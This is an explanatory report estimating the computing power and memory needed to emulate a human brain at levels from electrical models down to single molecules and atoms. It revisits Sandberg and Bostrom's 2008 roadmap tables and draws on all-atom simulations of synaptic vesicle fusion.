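# The computing power needed to emulate a brain at the level of molecules and chemical reactions

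## What simulating a brain's chemistry involves

Whole brain emulation is the idea of copying a particular brain into software by scanning its structure in detail, building a model from the scan, and running the model so that it works as the original did. Nobody has done this for a mammal. Most plans treat the brain as an electrical network of nerve cells that send each other brief voltage pulses. Chemical reactions in those cells also affect what they do. For example, they make a connection between two cells stronger with use. An emulation could leave out nearly all of this chemistry, reduce it to a few numbers per connection, follow every molecule, or follow every atom. The most detailed of these options needs more than 10^20 times as much computing power as the least detailed.

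*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that later work still builds on, defines "emulation" more narrowly than "simulation". A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description. Suppose the brain's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for inputs I, and its outputs are g(x(t)). A model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation if its update rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

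*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this definition and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would contain the memory trace itself.

An emulation doesn't have to predict the original brain's future exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two nearly identical copies soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. This greatly relaxes the requirements for chemistry, because the emulation only has to produce a course of events that the same brain could have had, not reproduce where each molecule actually went. The definition still leaves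 the "chosen level" open, and Zanichelli and colleagues list as unresolved whether a faithful emulation must include individual molecules and the shapes they take.

### From calcium to a stronger synapse

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through its dendrites, a tree of fine branches, and sends signals along its axon, a thin cable. The axon passes signals to other neurons at synapses, where a narrow gap, the cleft, separates the two cells. The receiving side of most excitatory synapses, which push the next cell towards firing, is a dendritic spine, a tiny bulb on a thin neck. *Calcium dynamics in small spaces* (McCabe, Hernández Mesa and Rangamani, 2025) gives spine volumes of 0.04 to 0.29 cubic micrometres. A cubic micrometre is one femtolitre, a millionth of a billionth of a litre.

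When a voltage pulse reaches the end of the axon, small bubbles of membrane fuse with the cell's surface and release a neurotransmitter, usually glutamate, into the cleft. The cleft is only 20 to 50 nanometres wide, so the glutamate soon reaches the spine and binds to two kinds of receptor. Both are ion channels, proteins that form a pore in the membrane and let charged atoms through when they open. AMPA receptors open at once and let in mostly sodium, which shifts the voltage across the membrane. NMDA receptors let in calcium, but only when they have bound glutamate and the voltage has shifted far enough to dislodge the magnesium ion that plugs their pore.

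More calcium can then come through channels that respond to voltage alone and from stores inside the cell. McCabe and colleagues report that around 48% of adult spines contain such a store, the smooth endoplasmic reticulum. Calcium can itself trigger further release from this store, while pumps in the membrane push calcium back out.

Inside the spine, calcium acts as a second messenger, a small molecule or ion that relays signals from the cell's surface to its interior. It binds to the protein calmodulin, and together they activate enzymes. These include kinases, which attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and phosphatases, which remove them. Depending on how much calcium enters and for how long, the spine ends up with more or fewer AMPA receptors in its membrane. With more receptors, the same amount of glutamate produces a larger voltage change, so the synapse is stronger. Neuroscientists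 widely regard such changes in synaptic strength as a large part of how brains store memories. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of chemical species involved at about 200, though they say much of this may be redundancy. They also note that chemical processes in neurons run on timescales from under a millisecond to weeks.

The numbers of molecules involved can be very small. At a typical resting concentration of 0.1 micromoles per litre, a dendritic spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres holds about six free calcium ions.

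### The ladder of methods

Modellers have roughly five ways to represent all this, each with more detail than the one before.

A **compartment model** simulates a neuron's electrical activity. The modeller divides the neuron into segments short enough that one voltage describes each, then treats the membrane as a capacitor and the ion channels as variable resistors. The model tracks voltages and the fraction of channels open. It ignores nearly all the chemistry, although some versions add calcium. For a long time, almost all neuron modelling was of this kind. *Reaction-diffusion in the NEURON simulator* describes a field that treated the neuron as a circuit and turned to molecules only when large amounts of genome and protein data became available. Compartment models usually leave out even the spines. According to *How to train your neuron*, modelling every spine of a pyramidal cell (the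 main excitatory cell of the cortex) would require at least ten times as much computation, so modellers often adjust the properties of the dendrite's membrane to account for them instead. The largest detailed cortex simulation of 2025 is also electrical in this sense. The Allen Institute and its partners ran it on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, simulating a mouse cortex of about 9 million neurons.

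Coarser models also omit the neurons' branches. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each neuron just added up its inputs and fired at a threshold, and the synapses' strengths were fixed. The software can avoid storing the synapses by regenerating each one from a random seed whenever a pulse arrives. This works only if past activity doesn't change the synapses, but the chemistry in a spine records that activity.

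A **concentration model** adds the chemistry as averages. It tracks the amount of each substance in a volume that the modeller assumes to be well mixed, and uses equations for how fast the substances turn into one another. It ignores where the molecules are and the fact that they come in whole numbers. The second omission matters in a spine, where an average of six calcium ions may mean three at one moment and nine at the next. Sandberg and Bostrom point to modelling work in which chemical switches with two stable states lost that stability in volumes below a femtolitre, and every spine in the range above is smaller than that.

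Reaction-diffusion simulations account for where molecules are. Some use concentrations that vary from place to place, and others count molecules. *Modeling reaction–diffusion processes in simplified to complex astroglial branchlet geometries* (Keto, Seppälä and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of counting them. A **voxel-based simulation** divides the volume into small elements called voxels and stores how many molecules of each kind each voxel contains. Molecules react at random within a voxel and move at random to neighbouring ones. A **particle-based simulation** gives every modelled molecule its own position and moves it at random until it is close enough to a partner to react. Both methods ignore the water, and both treat a protein as a featureless object whose reaction rate has to come from outside the simulation.

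**Molecular dynamics** can, in principle, supply some of those numbers. It tracks the position and velocity of every atom, usually including those in the water, and moves each atom according to the forces on it. It can show a channel changing shape, but the standard form cannot simulate most chemical reactions because it fixes in advance which atoms are bonded to each other. Simulating a kinase as it attaches a phosphate group requires quantum mechanics, at least for the atoms that take part.

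### How much there is to simulate

A human brain takes up about 1.2 litres, or 1.2×10^15 cubic micrometres. (Sandberg and Bostrom use 1.4 litres. They also write that voxels of 10 micrometres a side would number 1.4×10^18, which is a slip: that count fits voxels of 0.1 micrometres, and the larger ones would number 1.4×10^12.)

Their figure of 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 synapses each gives 10^15 synapses. This is an upper estimate, ten times the number Feng and colleagues used. It leaves 1.2 cubic micrometres of tissue per synapse, including a share of everything else in the brain.

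Proteins take more work. Milo (2013), in *What is the total number of protein molecules per cell volume?*, starts from the mass of protein in a given volume of cell and divides by the mass of an average protein:

N/V = c_p / (l_aa × m_aa)

Here c_p is the protein density, about 0.2 grams per millilitre in mammalian cells; l_aa is the length of an average protein, about 400 amino acids; and m_aa is the mass of an average amino acid, 110 daltons (a dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom). An average protein then has a mass of 44,000 daltons, and dividing c_p by this mass gives about 2.7 million proteins per cubic micrometre. Milo gives a range of 2 to 4 million for bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. At 3 million, the brain would contain 3.6×10^21 protein molecules, or about 4×10^21.

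Direct counts of proteins are often lower. Milo added up published measurements protein by protein and got only 0.2 to 0.4 million proteins per cubic micrometre for one human cell line, and about 1 million for HeLa cells, a human line common in laboratories. Milo could not determine the cause, but suspected lost material or a calibration error more than a real shortage of protein. A later estimate supports that suspicion, at least for HeLa. *Estimating Total Quantitative Protein Content* uses values of 200 to 300 picograms of protein per HeLa cell and about 40,000 daltons per protein. With Milo's cell volume of 2,000 cubic micrometres, the middle of that range gives about 1.9 million proteins per cubic micrometre.

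For a brain, 4×10^21 proteins is probably still too high. That many average proteins would weigh about 290 grams, roughly as much as everything in the brain except water, and much of that is fat. The true number may be half as large or less, but a factor of two or three is negligible compared with the differences between the methods.

Water makes up nearly four fifths of the brain's mass, which is about 3×10^25 molecules of three atoms each. Adding the atoms of everything else brings the total to about 10^26, the same round figure that Sandberg and Bostrom use. Most of the atoms in an all-atom simulation of a brain would therefore belong to water.

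### What one spine costs

The computing power for a simulation in real time (one second of brain activity per second of computing) is a product of three numbers:

FLOPS = entities × operations per update × updates per second

FLOPS are floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) per second. The entities are the compartments, concentrations, molecules or atoms that the model has to update. The number of updates per second depends on the fastest process in the model, because the time step has to be short enough to capture it. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, which requires about 10^4 updates per second. A calcium ion crosses a voxel 20 nanometres wide in about a microsecond. The fastest chemical bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so molecular dynamics simulations need time steps of one or two femtoseconds.

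For a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres, with its share of the inventory, the formula gives something like this:

| Method | Entities | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment model | 1 compartment | 10^2 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| Concentration model | 200 concentrations | 50 | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| Voxels, 20 nm wide | 10^4 voxels × 200 substances | 50 | 10^6 | 10^14 |
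| Particles | 3×10^5 proteins | 10^2 | 10^6 | 3×10^13 |
| Molecular dynamics | 8×10^9 atoms | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^28 |

The operation counts are rough. The count for the compartment is based on a published tally, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, of 1,200 operations per millisecond for a standard model of the ion channels. The count for atoms uses Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance of 1,000 operations per molecule. The counts in between are guesses that could be off by a factor of ten either way.

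The voxel row requires more computing power than the particle row, so the rows are ordered by detail and only loosely by computing power. The voxel figure is also a worst case. Most of the two million counts are zero, because only 300,000 proteins are spread over them, and a well-written program spends no time on zeros. The modeller also chooses the number of voxels. Keto and colleagues simulated practically the same volume, 1.6 cubic micrometres, with as few as 25 subvolumes in one program and as many as 164,309 in another. *Calmodulin controls spatial and temporal specificity of calcium-induced calcium release* simulates a stretch of dendrite in which a single voxel at the membrane measures 0.12 cubic micrometres, more than this whole spine. In a program that updates every voxel at every step, halving the voxels' width takes 32 times the work, because there are eight times as many voxels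 and the steps must be a quarter as long, since diffusion time is proportional to the square of distance.

Existing particle simulations also leave out most of the proteins. *Integration of Biochemical and Electrical Signaling* describes spatial simulations with random reactions as tractable for a femtolitre containing a few thousand molecules, but hardly usable for an entire neuron.

Simulating the spine atom by atom takes about 3×10^14 times as much computing power as the particle version. The shorter time step accounts for a factor of a billion, the number of atoms for about 30,000, and the extra arithmetic for ten. By Feng and colleagues' specifications, the LineShine supercomputer has a theoretical peak of 2.7×10^18 FLOPS across its 22,680 nodes. If it ran at that peak, a single node could run the particle version in real time, but the whole machine would need about a century to simulate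 one second of the atomic version.

### Scale separation

Whether an emulation needs the lower levels depends on scale separation, which means that one can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without simulating the small scale. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which around 10^23 atoms can interact with the light. In many lasers, physicists can still predict how the light grows and fades from equations for the light alone, because the atoms respond so much faster than the light changes that their combined effect at any moment depends only on the light at that moment. Similarly, one can emulate an old computer by simulating its logic operations on bits, without simulating its electrons.

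Their counterexample is turbulence. In a turbulent fluid, large swirls feed smaller ones across a continuous range of sizes, with no gap where a modeller could safely stop, and they conclude that large-scale prediction is impossible without simulating the entire small scale. This is a little too pessimistic as a guide to the brain. The equations for turbulent water treat it as a continuous substance, and they work because even the smallest swirls are far larger than a molecule. A modeller can therefore ignore detail below some scale, though that scale is smaller than one would like. Similarly, if concentrations turn out to be too crude for a spine, the emulation may need only the next finer level of detail, rather than atoms.

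The computing power needed depends on where the brain has such a floor. If it lies at the synapse, a few numbers and a rule for updating them can replace all 200 chemical species, and the emulation needs about as much computing power as an electrical model. If it lies between single molecules and concentrations, the emulation has to simulate the chemistry of each synapse. If there is no floor above the atoms, the last row of the table applies to the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom make it a key assumption that a floor exists somewhere between the atomic and macroscopic scales, and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without one.

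Early evidence is mixed on how much small-scale detail a model needs. McCabe and colleagues describe a 2019 concentration model in which one pathway downstream of calcium did not respond to fast calcium oscillations and, in effect, summed calcium over time. Such a pathway keeps small-scale detail from affecting later steps. They also cite a study that could reproduce the calcium bursts seen in experiments only by including randomness in the model. Keto and colleagues ran matched models of calcium and calmodulin in particle-based, voxel-based and concentration-based programs and got broadly consistent results, which is encouraging, though a system of one ion and one binding protein is an easy test.

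Randomness alone is not a reason to track every molecule. Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses, so small events do sometimes have large effects. But if the simulation only has to produce a course of events that the original brain could have had, a reduced model (one that needs less computing power and is fitted to match the detailed model's inputs and outputs) can choose outcomes at random, provided it gives them the right probabilities. Finer detail is needed only when it changes those probabilities in a way the reduced model has no variable for.

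One can test this by simulating the same piece of tissue at two levels of detail and comparing the results. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a "gold standard" model at the highest resolution possible, then coarsening it until the results differ noticeably. For a single dendritic spine, today's computers can compare a model that tracks concentrations with one that tracks individual particles. If the standard were a model that tracks every atom, all of LineShine running at its theoretical peak for a full day would simulate only about 30 microseconds.

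## The 2008 roadmap's estimates for chemical and molecular detail

For estimates covering a whole brain, later authors still refer to two tables in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which list the memory and computing power an emulation would need at different levels of detail. The levels run from broad modules of thought (level 1) to quantum states (level 11). Each level from 5 to 10 includes what the coarser levels cover and adds more detail.

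Level 5 is the compartment model, with its voltages and ion channels. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules that a cell's chemistry makes and uses up. Level 7 adds the concentrations of proteins and how actively the cell reads its genes. Level 8 adds how proteins have joined into complexes, level 9 adds where in the cell those complexes are, and level 10 adds the random behaviour of single molecules.

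Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 operations to update each entity at each time step, at all six levels. Multiplying the number of entities by 1,000 and by the number of steps per second gives the FLOPS. The last column shows how long the LineShine supercomputer, at its theoretical peak, would take to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Level | Entities | Steps per second | FLOPS | Memory (bytes) | LineShine time |
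|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Electrical | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^16 | 1 hour |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^16 compartments × 100 metabolites | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^18 | 6 weeks |
| 7. Proteins | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins and metabolites | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^19 | 14 months |
| 8. States of complexes | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins × 10 states | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^20 | 12 years |
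| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins and metabolites × 100 states or locations | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^21 | 12,000 years |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3×10^26 | 10^17 years |

The memory figures are based on one byte per state variable up to level 9 and 31 bytes per molecule at level 10. Level 9 would need a zettabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for the world's total digital storage in 2025, and level 10 would need about 19,000 times that amount.

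Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level if computers kept improving at the same pace. For metabolites, the date is 2044 on the trend for supercomputers and 2087 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. For single molecules, the dates are 2111 and 2201. These dates deserve little weight. The roadmap cites a 2004 study in which Erik DeBenedictis expected heat to limit conventional machines to somewhere between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. LineShine is already in that range, and level 6 needs 10,000 times more computing power than the top of it.

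### Metabolites

Going from level 5 to level 6 multiplies the number of state variables by 100, but the computing power by 1,000. The extra factor of ten arises because the roadmap allows 1,000 operations for a whole compartment with about ten state variables at level 5, but 1,000 for a single metabolite at level 6.

A thousand operations is a lot for one concentration. The program has to add up the reactions that produce or consume the substance, at perhaps five operations each, so 1,000 operations would cover 200 reactions. The number seems to come from level 5, where it roughly matches the 1,200 operations counted for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard model of ion channels. But that count is per millisecond, and the level 5 total applies it at every step, ten times per millisecond. So even this electrical baseline is probably ten times too high, and should be about 10^21 FLOPS.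 With 50 operations per concentration, as in the estimate for a single spine, the level 6 total falls from 10^25 to 5×10^23 FLOPS.

The table also has the program update every metabolite 10,000 times a second, a rate that Sandberg and Bostrom take from the opening of ion channels. This is reasonable for calcium in a dendritic spine, but the two write elsewhere in the roadmap that most of the body's 2,000 to 2,500 metabolites take seconds or longer to change. If one substance in ten needs the short time step and the program updates the others once a second, level 6 comes to 5×10^22 FLOPS, or about 50 times the corrected electrical baseline.

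The memory figure, by contrast, is too low, because one byte can hold only 256 different values. If the amount of a substance takes an hour to double, the program updates it 36 million times in that hour. Each update changes the amount by far less than one byte can register, so the program would round every change to zero and the amount would never grow. Substances that change slowly need either more bytes or fewer updates. Four bytes each would be plenty for most of them, and would raise the memory for level 6 only from 10^18 to 4×10^18 bytes.

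The size of the compartments is a harder problem to fix. Dividing the brain into 10^16 compartments gives each a volume of 0.12 cubic micrometres, about the same as one dendritic spine. Chance matters in compartments this small, but the method used for levels 6 to 8 ignores it.

### Proteins and their states

Levels 7 and 8 keep the same compartments and time step, and only add more things to track. A thousand proteins and metabolites per compartment seems a fair guess. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a database of about 3,000 proteins related to human synapses, and think many have no part in the synapse's actual processing. The time step is again shorter than necessary for much of this. They say gene expression changes over minutes to hours, and a model of it could use much longer steps unless it followed individual proteins.

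The assumption of ten states per protein is weaker. A protein with ten sites where kinases can attach a phosphate group has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states, not counting the complexes it can join. Sandberg and Bostrom write that if too many kinds of protein molecule matter, an emulation may have to store data for each molecule individually.

Dividing the brain's proteins among the table's state variables shows how close that point is. With 4×10^21 proteins in 10^16 compartments, each compartment holds about 400,000 proteins, or 400 copies of each kind if there are 1,000 kinds. If each kind has ten states, each state variable covers about 40 copies. At level 9, with 100 combinations of state and location, each variable covers only about four, so a program might as well track every molecule individually.

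Level 9 needs 1,000 times the computing power of level 8. The additional locations increase the requirement by a factor of 10, and shortening the time step from 100 microseconds to one increases it by a factor of 100. Sandberg and Bostrom write that a model with individual ion channels and enzymes would need time steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter than 100 microseconds, and one microsecond is in the middle of that range.

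An emulation might not need either level, even if protein complexes turn out to be important. Sandberg and Bostrom think it likely that synapses are reliable only because their proteins form complexes or work on membranes, which would protect them from the noise of small numbers. But they add that a model may need only the statistics of the complexes. In that case the modeller could study a few complexes in detail, work out how often they switch, and put those probabilities into a much coarser model.

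### Two methods in one row

The roadmap's estimate for level 10, 10^43, is 10 trillion times its estimate for level 9. It describes level 10 as "molecule positions, or a molecular mechanics model of the entire brain", which are two different methods. Tracking the positions of molecules is a particle-based simulation, with time steps of about a microsecond, while a molecular mechanics model that follows the motion of atoms is molecular dynamics, with time steps of about a femtosecond.

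The row uses the 10^15 steps per second of molecular dynamics, but its entities are whole molecules, as in a particle-based simulation. A count of 10^25 molecules only makes sense if most are water, which a particle-based simulation leaves out. An average protein contains about 6,000 atoms, so the 1,000 operations the row allows for it are fewer than one per atom.

For a particle-based simulation of the proteins alone, a microsecond is a sensible step. A protein inside a cell typically drifts several nanometres in that time, which is roughly its own width. Keeping the roadmap's 1,000 operations per update gives:

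4×10^21 proteins × 10^3 operations × 10^6 steps per second = 4×10^30 FLOPS

With 100 operations, as in the estimate for a single spine, the total would be 4×10^29. The roadmap's figure is more than twelve orders of magnitude higher than 4×10^30. Nine of those orders come from using femtosecond time steps instead of microsecond ones, and the rest come from following 10^25 molecules instead of 4×10^21.

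Tracking every protein takes about as much computing power as level 9, because level 9 has one state variable for every four proteins. The huge jump in the roadmap's table comes between particles and atoms, but it is hard to see because both are on the same row.

A particle-based program also needs less memory. It moves molecules at random, so it doesn't have to store their velocities, which take up 14 of the 31 bytes per molecule. At the remaining 17 bytes each, 4×10^21 proteins take 7×10^22 bytes, about four times the world's storage instead of 19,000 times.

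This estimate leaves out small molecules. Any substance at 5 millimoles per litre has as many molecules as all the proteins combined, and glutamate in brain tissue exceeds that concentration. Tracking every small molecule individually would raise the total by a factor of ten or more. A modeller would probably treat the abundant substances as concentrations, since chance hardly affects a substance with hundreds of thousands of copies in a spine, and track individual molecules only for scarce ones such as free calcium.

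Using molecular dynamics and counting atoms instead raises the total to 10^26 × 10^3 × 10^15 = 10^44 FLOPS. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) cites a physical limit of 10^40 operations per second per kilogram for a computer that uses single atoms as bits. A computer at that limit would need to weigh at least ten tonnes to simulate a brain of a little over a kilogram in real time.

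The two methods differ just as sharply in the energy they need. Sandberg also discusses the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases a bit, which is about 3×10^-21 joules at room temperature. If each operation erased only one bit at this limit, which is far more efficient than any real machine, the particle simulation would need about 12 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large power stations. The atomic simulation would need nearly a thousandth of the Sun's output. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody has built one that comes close to the limit.

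### How deep the experts thought an emulation must go

The roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford attended by people from neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. An informal poll of participants found an apparent consensus that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire pulses, without detailed ion channels. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that once researchers understood the basics, most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5.

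This is thin evidence, because the roadmap thanks only 13 workshop participants by name, and some of them, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord, were not neuroscientists. The agreement on levels 4 to 6 is also loose, because the estimates for those levels in the roadmap's table range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS.

John Fiala, who presented the original version of the levels at the workshop, thought level 4 was the minimum that could capture what is specific to an individual brain. But he thought it would probably take level 6 or deeper to fully capture what ion channels, second messengers, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computation.

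The items on Fiala's list call for different levels of detail. Ion channels are already in level 5. Second messengers need level 6 unless a simpler rule can replace them, and changes in proteins may need level 7. Randomness is a weaker argument for modeling more detail, since whether a synapse releases its neurotransmitter can be set at random even in a level 4 model. Levels 6 to 8 work with averages, so they wouldn't produce the randomness.

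Sandberg later used the poll in a model of when emulation might arrive. Citing the workshop consensus, he drew the necessary level at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrical models, with a spread of one level. The model therefore assumes that level 8 or 9 is rarely needed. Even so, computers never became powerful enough in 20% of 100,000 runs, and in 51% when he used a different set of historical data on computer performance. He concluded that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the protein level. The units don't match, since 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions per second and the protein row is 10^26 FLOPS, so it is hard to say exactly where he would put the limit.

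*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a larger and more recent poll, of 312 neuroscientists. Of those who answered the question, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. This seems to support levels 4 and 5, but a majority also thought that reading a memory out of a preserved brain would, in at least some instances, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules. The only features that a majority ruled out were at the scale of atoms or smaller.

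These answers are compatible, because measuring a molecule is different from simulating it. Someone might need to count the AMPA receptors in a spine to find the synapse's strength, and then store that strength as a single number. The survey is therefore better evidence about scanning than about computing power. Its response rates were also low, at 12% among memory specialists and 7% among other neuroscientists.

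### The 2025 position on hardware

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They cite the roadmap's estimates as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS, which covers level 3, a network of whole populations of neurons, through level 9. They omit level 10's estimate of 10^43 without explaining why, but 10^30 is a good upper end for any level of detail coarser than atoms.

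Their range for storage is less useful because its upper end, 1.12×10^28 bits, is wrong. They take it from an appendix to the roadmap, which gives it for an ordinary electrical model. That model has 10^15 compartments with 14 bytes each, or 1.12×10^17 bits, so the printed figure is too high by a factor of 100 billion. It is even larger than the memory for level 10. The same appendix lists two molecular estimates based on how much computing the molecules themselves might do: Paul Thagard's 10^23 FLOPS for proteins and Jack Tuszynski's 10^28 for microtubules.

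Zanichelli and colleagues see molecular dynamics as a way to supply coarser models with numbers, such as those describing how a channel opens. They don't expect emulations to run it directly. They want experiments to determine how much detail is enough, starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can collect data on structure, activity and molecules from the same animal.

For hardware, they work through two examples, both electrical. One uses neurons without branches, and the other uses neurons with five compartments and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither includes long-term changes in synapses, so, as they point out, these emulations couldn't form new memories. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.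 That FLOPS figure is a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for level 5, which has 10,000 compartments per neuron.

Claims that existing computers can nearly emulate a human brain refer to models of this kind. For instance, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) says that an emulation would take something like an entire data centre. One of the largest data centres that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 GPUs have a theoretical peak of about 10^20 FLOPS at low precision. Adding metabolites would take about 500 data centres of that size by the reduced estimate of 5×10^22 FLOPS, and 100,000 by the roadmap's original estimate.

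## One neurotransmitter release site simulated atom by atom

Biophysicists have already simulated, with every atom included, the small piece of a synapse where a vesicle, a tiny bubble of neurotransmitter at the end of an axon, fuses with the cell's outer membrane. The speeds these simulations reached are a better guide to the computing power needed to simulate a brain atom by atom than assuming 1,000 operations per atom, which is too low.

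### How a simulation moves the atoms

A molecular dynamics program works out the forces on the atoms from a **force field**, a formula for the energy of the whole system:

U = U_bonds + U_angles + U_twists + U_contact + U_electric

U_bonds is the sum of k(r − r_0)² over all chemical bonds, which treats each bond as a spring with current length r, natural length r_0 and stiffness k. U_angles and U_twists are similar sums for the angles between bonds and for rotation around them. U_contact is the sum of 4ε[(σ/r)^12 − (σ/r)^6] over pairs of atoms not bonded to each other, where r is the distance between them and ε and σ depend on the kinds of atom. This term stops atoms from overlapping and makes them attract weakly when slightly further apart. U_electric is the sum of q_1 q_2 / (4πε_0 r), where q_1 and q_2 are the charges of each pair.

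The force F on an atom is the rate at which U falls as the atom moves. Dividing by the atom's mass m gives its acceleration, and the program then updates the velocity v and position x over a time step Δt:

v(t + Δt/2) = v(t − Δt/2) + Δt × F(t)/m

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt × v(t + Δt/2)

Most of the computation goes into the forces between pairs of atoms. A system of 5.9 million atoms has 17 trillion pairs, but contact forces fade so quickly that programs usually ignore them beyond about 1.1 nanometres. At the density of water, about 560 atoms lie within that distance of any given atom, which gives 280 pairs per atom when each pair is counted once. An allowance of 1,000 operations per atom is therefore too small, because it leaves fewer than four operations per pair, and calculating the square of the distance between two atoms takes eight.

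Electrical forces fade too slowly to ignore between distant atoms. Simulations usually handle them with particle-mesh Ewald summation, which splits the electrical energy into a part that fades quickly with distance and a smooth remainder. The program calculates the first part pair by pair for nearby atoms. For the remainder, it spreads the charges over a grid and uses a Fourier transform, which breaks the pattern of charge into waves whose energies are easy to calculate. The work then grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms, instead of with the square of that number.

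The time step must be short because the program assumes that the force is constant during each step. If the step is too long, an atom on a stiff bond overshoots, a larger force sends it back, and it overshoots further each time until the simulation becomes unusable. For a spring that vibrates once in a time T, the update rule above is stable only if Δt is less than T/π. The fastest bonds, those to hydrogen atoms, vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds, so the limit is about 3 femtoseconds, and accuracy requires a step nearer 1 femtosecond. Many programs hold the lengths of these bonds fixed, which allows steps of 2 femtoseconds.

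### A vesicle and four protein complexes

Three SNARE proteins are mainly responsible for fusing the vesicle with the outer membrane. Synaptobrevin is anchored in the vesicle, and syntaxin-1 and SNAP-25 are on the outer membrane. They zip together into a stiff bundle of four helices, which pulls the two membranes towards each other. Synaptotagmin-1 detects the calcium that triggers release, and complexin helps to keep the vesicle from fusing too early.

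Rizo, Sari and colleagues (2022), in *All-atom molecular dynamics simulations of Synaptotagmin-SNARE-complexin complexes*, wanted to see how this machinery is arranged just before release and how fusion starts. Both are hard to observe in experiments because the proteins are small and sit between two membranes, and fusion is very fast. That speed gave the researchers some hope of simulating it. In fast synapses of the rat cerebellum, only 60 microseconds pass between calcium entering and the current in the receiving cell. Calcium binding, fusion, the spread of neurotransmitter and the opening of receptors all have to happen in that time, so they reasoned that fusion might take just a few microseconds.

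Their smallest systems had 1.7 million atoms, with four SNARE complexes between two flat membranes. In 750 nanoseconds the complexes drew the membranes together but did not fuse them. Next they replaced one flat membrane with a vesicle 24 nanometres across (real synaptic vesicles are about 40), which brought the total to 3.2 million atoms. The vesicle flattened against the membrane and stayed there, even after they heated the system to 52 °C. Artificial vesicles in the laboratory form similar broad contact zones, which take seconds to minutes to fuse, so vesicles in a synapse probably don't fuse this way.

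The largest systems had 5.1 to 5.9 million atoms and included pieces of synaptotagmin. Two of them also had pieces of complexin, part of which kept bumping into the vesicle, and the membranes in these two touched only at a point. Rizo and colleagues suggest that complexin holds the SNAREs like a loaded spring. In their final run, they left complexin out and attached calcium to synaptotagmin to see whether synaptotagmin would detach from the SNAREs. It stayed bound for all 439 nanoseconds. From its binding strength, they had estimated that it takes at least 500 microseconds on average to detach, so they would have seen this happen only if calcium sped it up about a thousandfold.

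Together, these simulations covered 3.1 microseconds, and none showed fusion. The largest ran at 16 nanoseconds a day on 48 nodes of Frontera, a supercomputer in Texas. At that speed, simulating the 60 microseconds that fusion takes in a real synapse would require ten years.

The results also depend heavily on how the modellers initially arranged the proteins. Reviewers for the journal eLife asked them to state their assumptions about this arrangement and what they had left out, such as Munc13 and Munc18, two proteins that help the SNAREs assemble. Rizo and colleagues ran each system only once because they preferred to use their computer time on different arrangements. They say the work can't settle anything, and present it as a source of ideas for experiments.

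A later simulation by Rizo, Sari, Jaczynska and colleagues (2024), reported in *Molecular mechanism underlying SNARE-mediated membrane fusion enlightened by all-atom molecular dynamics simulations*, did show fusion. It started with the SNAREs zipped further, into the short linkers that join the helices to the parts inside the membranes. At 77 °C, the vesicle fused in less than 2 microseconds. Fusion began when the linkers helped the oily tails of lipids from the two membranes to meet, which only a fairly fine-grained model could show. A typical system had 5.2 million atoms, and 40 nodes simulated 28 nanoseconds per day, so 2 microseconds would take about ten weeks.

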